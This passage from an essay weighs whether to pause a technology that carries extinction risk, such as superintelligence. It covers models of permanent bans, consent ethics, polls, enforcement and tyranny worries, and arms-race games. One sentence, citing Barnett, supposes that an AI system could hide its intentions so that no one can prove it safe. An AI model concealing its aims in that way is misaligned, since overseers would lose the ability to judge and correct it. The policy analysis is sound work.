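3. If the pause is certain to end, the chance of an OK outcome is 0.995 × 0.94, or about 93.5%.
4. The pause is therefore better if (1 − q) × 93.5% is more than 88%, which is true when q is below about 5.9%.

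The reader's comparison was too favorable to the pause, because it weighed the chance that the pause would become permanent against the whole 12% risk from AI. A five-year pause removes only half of that risk, so the limit on that chance is about half as high.

Halving or doubling one input at a time changes the limit as follows:

| Input | Starting value | Limit on q if halved | Limit on q if doubled |
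|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 12% | Pause always loses | 18.7% |
| Risk after the pause | 6% | 8.8% | Pause always loses |
| Background risk | 0.1% a year | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Length of the pause | 5 years | 6.1% | 5.4% |

The risks from building the technology now and after the pause matter most, because the pause is only worth having if it lowers the risk. If the risk is still 12% after five years, pausing is worse than building now, even if the pause is certain to end. Background risk matters much less. It alone would have to reach about 1.3% a year, 13 times the starting value, to make a five-year pause worse than building now.

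### Is a world without the technology worth so little?

The test assumes that a permanent pause is no better than extinction. This is hard to believe in the running example, where the technology would prevent about half of all deaths. A world without it would carry on much as ours does now, and could still develop other technologies and perhaps settle other stars.

The assumption is more plausible for superintelligence. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that people worried about existential risk commonly agree with Bostrom that never building advanced AI would be tragic. But Bostrom told UnHerd that an existential catastrophe must have "some sort of indefinite longevity", so a ban that ended after a century would not qualify. Humanity would still run a background risk of about 9.5% over that century. Research during the ban would therefore have to reduce the technology's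 risk to about 2.7% for waiting to do as well as building now at a 12% risk.

Maxipok depends on a similar assumption, which MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy" in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). It holds that nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that this may be true because many civilisations that start out good enough would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. A dictator with permanent power, for example, could make the future anything from terrible to excellent, and might never care what is morally best.

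They also describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people at any one time, with no war and very little suffering. By ordinary moral intuitions, it has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. But a total utilitarian would give it about a trillionth of the value of a future with the 10^23 people who could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster. If humanity could build such a utopia without superintelligence, whether a permanent ban is a catastrophe depends largely on whether value keeps growing in proportion to the number of happy people.

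If a permanently paused world has half the value of a successful launch, rather than none, the limit on q in the running example rises from 5.9% to 12.6%. If it has more than about 88% of that value, pausing is better even if the pause is certain to be permanent.

A pause that ends could also make the future better or worse. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

Change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

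P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 marks the world without the action, and 1 marks the world with it. Maxipok counts only the first part, which comes from the change in P. In the paper's example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. The first part is +1% and the second is −5%, so maxipok recommends the world government even though it is the worse option.

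If the measures needed to enforce a five-year pause did similar damage, the limit on q would fall from 5.9% to about 1%. But MacAskill and Assadi also suggest that delaying advanced AI could give humanity more time to think before making decisions that may last forever. If this made the future 5% better, the limit would rise to 10.4%.

### Do bans last?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) divides past moratoriums into two groups. Some ended quickly, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and a 2014 American one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Others became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. Governments can also extend a pause they meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear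 power stations.

Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. That range is well above 5.9%, but it is not an estimate of q, because such restrictions could end after 15 or 50 years.

*How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) provides better evidence. It tracks more than 800 state policies that American voters have narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Because the votes were close, the two groups of policies should have been similar in other ways. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them.

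This shows that a ban could easily last for a century, which is a short time by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*. If a fifth of the surviving bans ended every century, only about 11% would remain after a thousand years. The share might be higher, because the effect of a vote fades more slowly over time. But Freitas-Groff found that policies don't last as long when they attract more interest, and people would be unlikely to forget a ban on a technology that could make them rich or cure their diseases.

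Barnett gives two reasons why a pause in AI might continue by default. If companies have to prove that a system is safe, they may fail for decades or even centuries, because a system could hide its intentions. Computer hardware would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could lead to a sudden jump in AI abilities that governments might be afraid to allow. Yet he also argues that, as training becomes cheaper, a pause probably could not last more than a few decades without a global police state.

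In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom likewise argues that a pause's chance of becoming permanent depends on its type. If the leading company pauses voluntarily, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom also compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting a little longer.

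Many supporters of a pause do not want it to last forever. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Malo Bourgon, who supports an international agreement to halt development, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to have a superintelligence that people could steer towards good ends. But these supporters would not control a ban once it existed. Barnett thinks people who fear for their jobs, or who like the world as it is, might keep it in place.

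The ten-percent rule has one advantage here, because it stops applying once most experts no longer put the risk above 10%, which is much easier to achieve than proof of safety. A regulator could also make the ban expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it.

### Would it reduce the other dangers?

Background risk counts against a pause only if the technology would reduce it. A medical technology would not make nuclear war less likely, so humanity would face the same danger of war with or without a pause. For such a technology, the background term drops out of the test, and the limit on q rises slightly to 6.4%.

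Bostrom thinks superintelligence could do more, such as helping governments avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. *Differential technological development* made an early attempt to estimate the effect, using a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The estimate suggested that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. But it relies on forecasts that are now 18 years old, and AI may also add to the background risk before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom warns that less capable systems could help more people make biological weapons. If so, a pause that left those systems in use would be more dangerous than the test assumes.

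The argument that delay loses little also depends on humanity somehow ending most of its background risk. If that risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, and a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival would be worth a delay of about ten years instead of 10 million. Some writers therefore argue that humanity is living through a "time of perils". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2020 paper Bostrom summarises, thinks people have become advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. He argues that faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the risk for a while.

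### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model shows how long to wait if background risk is the only cost of waiting. Humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. If the system's aims match human ones, humanity achieves its full potential, and if they do not, humanity goes extinct. The chance of success from launching in year t is:

W(t) = S(t) × (1 − r(t))

Here S(t) is the chance of surviving background risk until year t, and r(t) is the risk of launching then. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − r(t), grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk. If safety research lowers the launch risk at a continuous rate k, and b is the background risk, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches:

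r* = b / (k + b)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety research that cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, r* is about 1%. In the running example, the launch risk halves every five years. If it kept doing so, k would be about 0.139 and r* about 0.7%. The best time to launch would be after about 20 years, with a 97% chance of success, compared with 88% for launching immediately.

The ten-percent rule would stop forbidding a launch after about 16 months, when the risk fell to 10%. On Binder's model, the rule is far too lax when safety research is going well. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, launching at a 10% risk is right only if research is cutting the risk by less than about 0.9% a year.

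In the model, the best choice is to launch immediately if research makes no progress, however high the risk. A constant background risk would eventually kill everyone anyway, so even a 1% chance of success is better than none. This is the least convincing part of the model, because it assumes that nobody will ever find a safer way to reduce the other dangers.

Binder leaves out the possibility that a pause becomes permanent. If the chance of this builds up over time, it works just like background risk and is easy to add. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent. In the running example, b rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the best time to launch is after three and a half years, when the risk has fallen to about 7.4%. The wait is much shorter than before, but the risk at launch is still below 10%.

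In the model, a safety discovery could also backfire. A government that fears for its own survival may act as if background risk were 1% a year. If research is cutting the launch risk by a tenth each year, that government would launch at a risk of about 9%, while the right level for humanity is about 1%. Publishing a technique that lowers the risk from 15% to 8% might then lead the government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

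### The rule without the impersonal view

Many people do not accept that failing to create a happy person is a loss in the way that killing one is. Barnett identifies four assumptions behind *Astronomical Waste*, and doubts them all:

- Two galaxies full of happy people are twice as good as one.
- Replacing everyone now alive with different people would have no significant moral cost.
- A civilisation that develops after a long delay would be just as valuable as one that develops soon.
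- Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits today.

His objection to the third starts from a claim that people who worry about AI often make, that human values are fragile and a machine could easily get them wrong. If values are that fragile, a million years of cultural and biological change could also alter them beyond recognition, so a very long delay might carry serious risks.

Someone who rejects the impersonal view has one less reason to set a limit far below 10%, because the unborn no longer add to the harm of extinction. The objection that a permanent pause would be an existential catastrophe also becomes much weaker. The remaining concern is the harm to people alive today, and a ban does not need to be permanent to do all of that harm. A 60-year-old who needs the technology to survive gains nothing if governments lift the ban after 50 years. Freitas-Groff's evidence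 that policies often last for decades is therefore more worrying on the person-affecting view than on the impersonal one.

To these people, the ten-percent rule limits the risk they can take with their own lives, and whether it is too strict or too lenient depends mainly on how much longer the technology would let them live. Bostrom argued in 2003 that they should not dismiss the possibility of very long lives. He thought technological forecasts were too unreliable to justify assigning less than about a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive to enjoy the settlement of space.

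People who are unsure which view is right could give weight to both through what Bostrom calls a "moral parliament". Bostrom admits that his own analysis from the impersonal view "might never get done", but Binder's model gives a rough idea of the result.

Suppose the technology in the running example would lengthen lives as much as Bostrom expects superintelligence to, and would also end background risk. Suppose too that its risk of killing everyone halves every five years. The company should then build when that risk falls to about 5% under Bostrom's person-affecting model, if today's death rate is used, and about 0.7% under Binder's. In both cases it would wait for years after the ten-percent rule stopped applying.

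## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. In the running example, 8 billion people would face a 12% risk of death, and nobody has asked for their permission. Even if they would gain on average, they can object that a few executives or officials have no right to gamble with their lives.

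Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery does not answer this objection. A heart patient can refuse an operation without stopping the patient in the next bed from having one, but people cannot choose separately whether to accept a technology that might kill everyone. If the company builds it, people who refused run the same risk as people who agreed, and a government ban would deny it to those who wanted it. Doctors sometimes operate on unconscious patients without consent because they cannot ask and a delay could be fatal. But most people can be asked, and five years of safety research would leave time to ask them.

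### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, denies that a large enough total benefit always makes a risk acceptable. In one of his examples, a chemical factory has a gas leak that only one person can repair. The manager can send him in, with a 90% chance that he dies, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

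Hansson also doubts that expected deaths are a good guide to a single enormous gamble. If a seat-belt law lowers expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance differences average out over many accidents. A nuclear war would be too large an event for this averaging to occur, and so would a launch that kills either nobody or everyone.

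He starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, since any resident could then veto all driving in a town. The problem with imagined consent is that theorists disagree about what the imagined people would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates this with two accounts of people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would assume they were equally likely to be anybody and choose the highest expected utility. People who disagree about whether to gamble on a dangerous technology will disagree about this choice too.

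Hansson therefore tries out a series of rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

1. A risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anyone. This lets one person's profit justify another person's danger.
2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car journey does her no good.
3. People may also impose the same risk on each other if each of them benefits overall. Drivers can then share the roads, but people cannot trade different kinds of risk.
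4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She can then live near a factory whose product she never uses, because other people live near the factories that supply her.
5. The system must also be equitable. Otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than if it lived outside society.

Hansson calls the last rule preliminary, and it leaves open how equal the shares must be. But the rule would require the company to show that the gamble is good for each person and that each gets a fair share of the gains.

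### Who gains and who loses

An adult's chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so the technology, which would halve it, gives a person about the same prospects as someone eight years younger. With rounded life expectancies for a rich country, and a risk that falls from 12% to 6% during a five-year wait, people of different ages can expect roughly this many more years:

| Age now | Never build | Build now | Build in five years |
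|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 68.6 | 73.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 41.4 | 44.7 |
| 80 | 9 | 12.3 | 11.5 |

Building now fails Hansson's test, because it shortens the 10-year-old's expected life. Building in five years is better for all three people than never building, although the 80-year-old would prefer not to wait.

These figures assume that everyone gets the technology. A 40-year-old who could never afford it would lose nearly five expected years if the company built it now, and about two if the company waited. Under Hansson's rule, benefits to other people cannot make up for this loss, so the company would have to guarantee access before it took the risk.

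Poorer people may have good reason to doubt such a guarantee. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a 2019 report on American opinion, found that 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those below $30,000. One explanation it offers is that people on low incomes are more likely to lose their jobs to automation.

### Justifying a gamble to each person

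Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also consider people one at a time, and hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person. They compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and do not add up weaker ones, so no number of cured headaches can outweigh one person's death. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick to explain how contractualists disagree about risk.

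In a hypothetical case, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves all of them but leaves each child with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. On the "ex post" approach, people judge a policy by its outcome. If doctors use the second vaccine, some child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this approach doctors should use the first. On Frick's "ex ante" approach, people judge a policy by each child's prospects beforehand, so doctors should use the second.

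Frick defends this by imagining only one child. Rüger calls her Ann and supposes that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anybody who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Even after some of the children had died, a doctor could honestly tell each family that the second vaccine had been the best choice for their child.

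Frick's approach favours waiting for the three people in the table. The 10-year-old loses five expected years if the company builds now instead of later, whereas the 80-year-old loses less than one if it waits. But if the only alternative is never building, the 80-year-old has the stronger complaint, losing 3.3 years if the company never builds, while the child loses only 1.4 if it builds now. Frick's approach would then allow the company to build at a 12% risk, even though this makes the child worse off. If some 40-year-olds would never get the technology even if it were built, they would lose nearly five years from building, and Frick's approach would rule it out.

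The approach gives a stranger result when it includes people who are already dying. Suppose a 20-year-old has a disease that will kill her within the year, and only the technology could cure her. Building now would give her more than 50 expected years of life. Nobody else has as strong a complaint, because a 12% risk of death takes fewer than ten expected years from even a newborn. Since contractualists do not add different people's complaints together, her complaint alone would seem to justify imposing that risk on 8 billion people.

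Rüger criticises Frick's approach for giving this kind of priority to people whose names are known. In one of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot Zeta, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will save them but leave them disfigured, at a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see which box holds Zeta, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being the one who dies. Each then has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain kills that one person and 9.52 if he injures the other 25, so Frick's approach implies that he should be allowed to kill. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make any difference.

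The ex post approach also has problems. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between the ex ante and ex post approaches as a dilemma. Counting actual outcomes makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, but if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An ex post contractualist would find it hard to approve either the technology, which might kill everyone, or a ban, which would almost certainly leave some young people to die of diseases the technology could have cured.

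Frick and Rüger both treat probabilities as measures of what people know. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by objective risk instead. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because whether a finished system would kill everyone may already be settled by how it works. In that case, the objective risk is close to either 0% or 100%, and the experts' 12% reflects only their ignorance. If the objective risk is close to 100%, everyone has, without yet knowing it, nearly the same complaint as someone facing certain death.

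### The people a refusal would leave to die

Supporters of the technology can reply that nobody consented to a ban either. A five-year wait gives up about 132 million expected lives, and the people who would lose them have as much right to a say as anyone else. If consent has to be unanimous, any one person could veto the ban as well as the technology.

The usual answer relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A surgeon needs permission to operate on a patient but not to leave a stranger alone. Similarly, a company that kills everyone has harmed them, while a company that never builds the technology has only failed to help. This distinction would also explain why the dying 20-year-old's claim does not win, since she is asking the company for help and 8 billion other people are asking it not to endanger them.

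The distinction between killing and letting die can be a matter of degree. If killing is no worse than letting die, the lives saved by building now match the expected deaths after about 36 years. If killing is twice as bad, this takes about 73 years, and if it is ten times as bad, more than 360. Someone who thinks killing is worse may therefore still accept the gamble, but only by counting the lives saved over a much longer period.

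A ban is also harder to defend in this way than a company's own decision not to build. A government that bans a medical technology is like someone who stops a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer, which is much closer to killing the swimmer than not attempting a rescue would be. But this lifeguard's boat has a 12% chance of killing everyone else in the water. Most people would let the other swimmers stop the boat, at least while somebody looked for a safer one. The swimmers' case would be weaker if nobody was looking, so a government that imposes a ban takes on some duty to pay for safety research and other treatments.

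*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that compensation often helps to justify everyday risks. Drivers, for example, carry insurance partly to compensate people they might hit. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### What the public says

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults online how likely, as a percentage, AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It adjusted the answers to represent the US population and estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. If Salamon's rule depended on the public instead of experts, its condition would have held. But the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would choose exactly zero. The answers also depended on the wording. In April, when the organisation offered verbal options instead of asking for a percentage,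 an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely".

In 2026 pollsters asked about the danger in different ways. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The results are compatible because a person can be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely.

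Concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%.

None of this shows how many people would refuse the risk. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought extinction likely and did name it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some voters may also think that politicians can do nothing about it.

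In polls, Americans mostly favour caution over prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These answers are more consistent with a five-year wait than with a permanent ban. They also fit YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), since people who expect large benefits have reason to want the technology eventually.

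A poll on consent would have to ask what probability of extinction people would accept, and in return for what. The American national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 stated an acceptable risk, but for a much smaller catastrophe, and they are not typical of the public. The closest thing to a public answer is a survey of 933 Australians reported in the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). In it, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. In a world of 8 billion people, an extinction risk of about one in 53 million a year would cause the same number of expected deaths.

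That is far stricter than the ten-percent rule, but few respondents can have had such a number in mind. It is also easy to ask for safety in a survey that does not mention what people would give up for it. The psychologist Noetel (2026) takes the survey to mean that the public expects AI to have its own regulation, as aviation, nuclear power and medicines do. The answers support this better than they support any particular threshold. A more useful survey would describe the possible cures and the option of waiting, then ask people to choose at several levels of risk. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) at least asks separately how likely extinction is and whether to speed AI up, slow it down or pause it.

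### What could stand in for consent

Since unanimous consent is impossible, somebody has to decide for people who disagree. *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis AI laboratories could believe they have democratic authorisation to pursue such disruptive technology. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's published principles for its AI model Claude, distinguishes transparency from legitimacy and argues that only public institutions can provide legitimacy. By the same reasoning, a company that published an honest 12% estimate would have told the public about the risk without getting its permission.

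*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises several tests that political philosophers have suggested for what permission would require. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that using this power requires reasons they can all follow. Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. A decision to run the risk would fail Rawls's test if it rested on a safety argument that only the company's engineers, or only its AI systems, could understand.

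A referendum treats voters as equals, but its organisers would have to show that voters understood the risk and could choose to wait. If 51% of the world's people voted to build, about 3.9 billion would face the danger without having agreed to it. Some of them would be children, who have no vote and the most years to lose. The organisers could require a large majority in every age group, which would at least stop the old from outvoting the young. A vote in a single country has the more basic flaw of excluding most of the people at risk. Even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the world's population. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and extinction would affect everyone.

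A legislature has more time than voters do to question experts, and it can attach conditions such as guaranteed access to treatment. But it would need to show that it was acting on its citizens' views and not the companies', which is difficult when few voters make AI a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that elites and institutions, not a popular mandate, mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low, and points to the power of the technology lobby. Legislators could partly address the suspicion that they were serving the companies by campaigning on the decision before making it.

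A treaty comes closest to including everyone at risk. Its supporters would have to show that the governments that signed it spoke for most of humanity, including poor countries, and that the benefits would reach people in all of them. Many governments do not answer to their citizens, so a signature is sometimes weak evidence of what people want. Giving every state a veto would also bring back the problem Hansson found with actual consent, since a small country could keep a cure from everyone else or a nervous ally could be bribed to agree.

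Any of these bodies would also need a way to reverse its decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the power to revoke consent as part of democratic legitimacy. Nobody can revoke consent after extinction, so an early vote to fund research should not count as permission to launch. The company would have to ask again just before the last step that people could still stop, when the experts would know more about the risk and some of the original voters would have changed their minds.

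## Objections about state power, progress and rival developers

A ban works only if somebody has the power to enforce it, and many people who accept that a technology is dangerous still fear that power. Others think a ban would discourage people from building new things, make enemies of other minds, or leave the technology to less careful developers abroad. Lawmakers can address much of the concern by writing the ban carefully, but no country can deal with foreign rivals alone.

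### Central control and tyranny

In *Ethical Design Patterns*, Salamon writes that the investor Peter Thiel worries that a totalitarian government hostile to progress will use existential risk as an excuse to seize power. Alexandros Marinos, a long-time LessWrong user, once favoured the forum's style of AI safety work but now opposes it. Salamon says he believes that campaigners are naive about how governments seize power, that AI safety gives officials a pretext for powers they want anyway, and that their involvement increases the danger.

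Salamon compares such a government to an AI system that behaves well in training to pursue other aims later. Officials may say they share a movement's goal and then use the movement to gather power. Her example is communism, which did not in fact help poor people.

With AI, enforcement would also become a bigger task over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could get today's 10^24 results with fewer than 10^22 operations, and inspectors would have to watch much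 smaller computers. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they would restrict research into better algorithms as well. This would avoid the need to monitor home computers, but it would let officials decide what some scientists may study.

Their main reply to fears of tyranny is that the present course is worse. They expect between one and ten people to control an obedient superintelligence, which might give those people unrivalled economic and military power. They add that the US government already has powers similar to those a ban would require, since it inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The reply is strong against someone who wants no restrictions but weaker against someone who wants lighter rules than a ban. It doesn't apply to a medical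 technology like the one in the running example, which would make its owner rich but not all-powerful.

Marinos's worry is greater still because the ten-percent rule applies only to companies. A government could close a company's laboratory and then build the same technology itself.

### The habit of building things

Salamon's Heuristic E, "be on the side of progress", is partly about character. People who build things acquire skills, make friends with other builders and learn to want others to succeed. She expects people who stop building to lose ability and good will. A society that got used to forbidding things might therefore lose far more than the technology it meant to ban.

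Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that choosing between technologies is different from opposing technology. Refusing radioactive toothpaste doesn't make someone a Luddite, she argues, and an AI that will probably destroy the world is a worse product. She also thinks narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, could bring much of the health progress people hope for.

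Grace points out that societies already hold back many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. One of her examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. She uses it to show that restraint is common, but it also supports the objection. At that rate, about 15 million people died over 30 years, and a vaccine might have saved many of them.

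The ten-percent rule itself would rarely block anything, but people might copy it for lesser dangers, where a mistaken ban would also cost lives.

### Treating other minds as enemies

Heuristic H, the rule against trying to control the whole universe, applies to people as well as machines. A group that tries to stop everyone else from building something claims a kind of control over them, and the others may fight back. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

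Grace answers that pushing for caution is cooperative because it also serves the interests of AI researchers, who presumably don't want to destroy the world and many of whom think AI might. She adds that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She accepts that AI companies might punish people who campaign against them, but she objects to calling the campaign a betrayal.

Heuristic I favours getting to know unfamiliar intelligences, in this case the machines themselves. Salamon thinks it explains part of Marinos's opposition. But it covers only minds that are not immediately dangerous, so it does not rule out banning a more dangerous successor. Declining to create a mind also harms no existing mind. A ban on new systems would conflict little with this heuristic if people could still use, study and talk to the present ones.

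Salamon thinks the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *On Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, is gradually reducing the conflict between her rule and Heuristic H.

### If one country stops, others will carry on

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but supporters of a ban make a similar point about acting alone. The treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

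A ban in one country can increase the danger. Suppose a law stops the company in the running example, whose technology has a 12% risk of killing everyone. A less careful rival abroad could build the same technology at a 20% risk, but would give up if the company built it first. If the rival is certain to build after the ban, the ban raises the risk from 12% to 20%. The ban lowers the risk only if the chance that the rival builds is below 60%, because 60% of 20% is 12%. But if the rival needs five more years, and safety research halves its risk in that time, the ban lowers the risk to 10% even if the rival is certain to build.

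Grace examines the rivalry as a game. Two players each have wealth worth 10, and building costs 1. If only one builds, it takes the other's wealth, unless the technology destroys everything. She works out the payoffs for a technology that is safe, one that is certain to destroy everything, and one with a 50% risk. The same method gives the figures for 10%:

| Your payoff if | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
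|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 | 7 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −2 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no risk of disaster, you should build whether or not your rival does, which makes it a true arms race. If disaster is certain, you should never build. If the risk is 50%, you should do the same as your rival, because holding back is better when your rival holds back (0 instead of −1) and building is better when your rival builds (−6 instead of −10).

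At a 10% risk of extinction, the game is still an arms race, in which each player does better by building even though both would prefer that neither did. But this assumes that extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it is more than eight times as bad, neither player gains by building alone at a 10% risk, and each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. At a 12% risk, six and a half times as bad is enough. For people who think extinction is that much worse than defeat, the main obstacle to holding back is a lack of trust, which inspections can reduce.

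Holding back can make sense even if a rival races ahead. In another of Grace's models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival puts all its effort into speed. If you put all of yours into safety, your chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero, but your rival gets half the benefit of your safety work. The best choice in the model is still to spend everything on safety, because making your rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace considers her models flawed but better than the assumption that a race always favours speed.

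She also thinks people overrate the economic pressure to build. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Many countries avoid cloning humans without a treaty requiring it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. These examples show that a race is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where companies and governments are already competing hard.

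One reader of Salamon's essay thought it was still possible to stop AI without a world government, because advanced systems need so many specialised chips that a project is as costly and noticeable as one that uses uranium. Another replied that a ban on large projects would push developers towards software that needs fewer chips, just as drug prohibition encouraged growers to breed stronger cannabis. Small groups could then make progress unobserved.

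### Who "we" are

One of Salamon's readers complained that the "we" in her rule doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Grace has a similar complaint about debates on slowing AI, in which "we" often means the United States or people who work on AI safety. If those groups have no good options, somebody else might. For example, people often say that the US cannot restrict AI because China would race ahead. If so, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied. She found dealing with them much like dealing with researchers in the US.

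Her essay suggests actions that many people could take. Researchers can refuse to work on dangerous projects, funders can move their money to safer ones, and laboratories can agree in advance on when to pause. Journals could verify a discovery and record who made it without publishing the details. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged something similar to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Grace guesses, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow AI down a fair amount.

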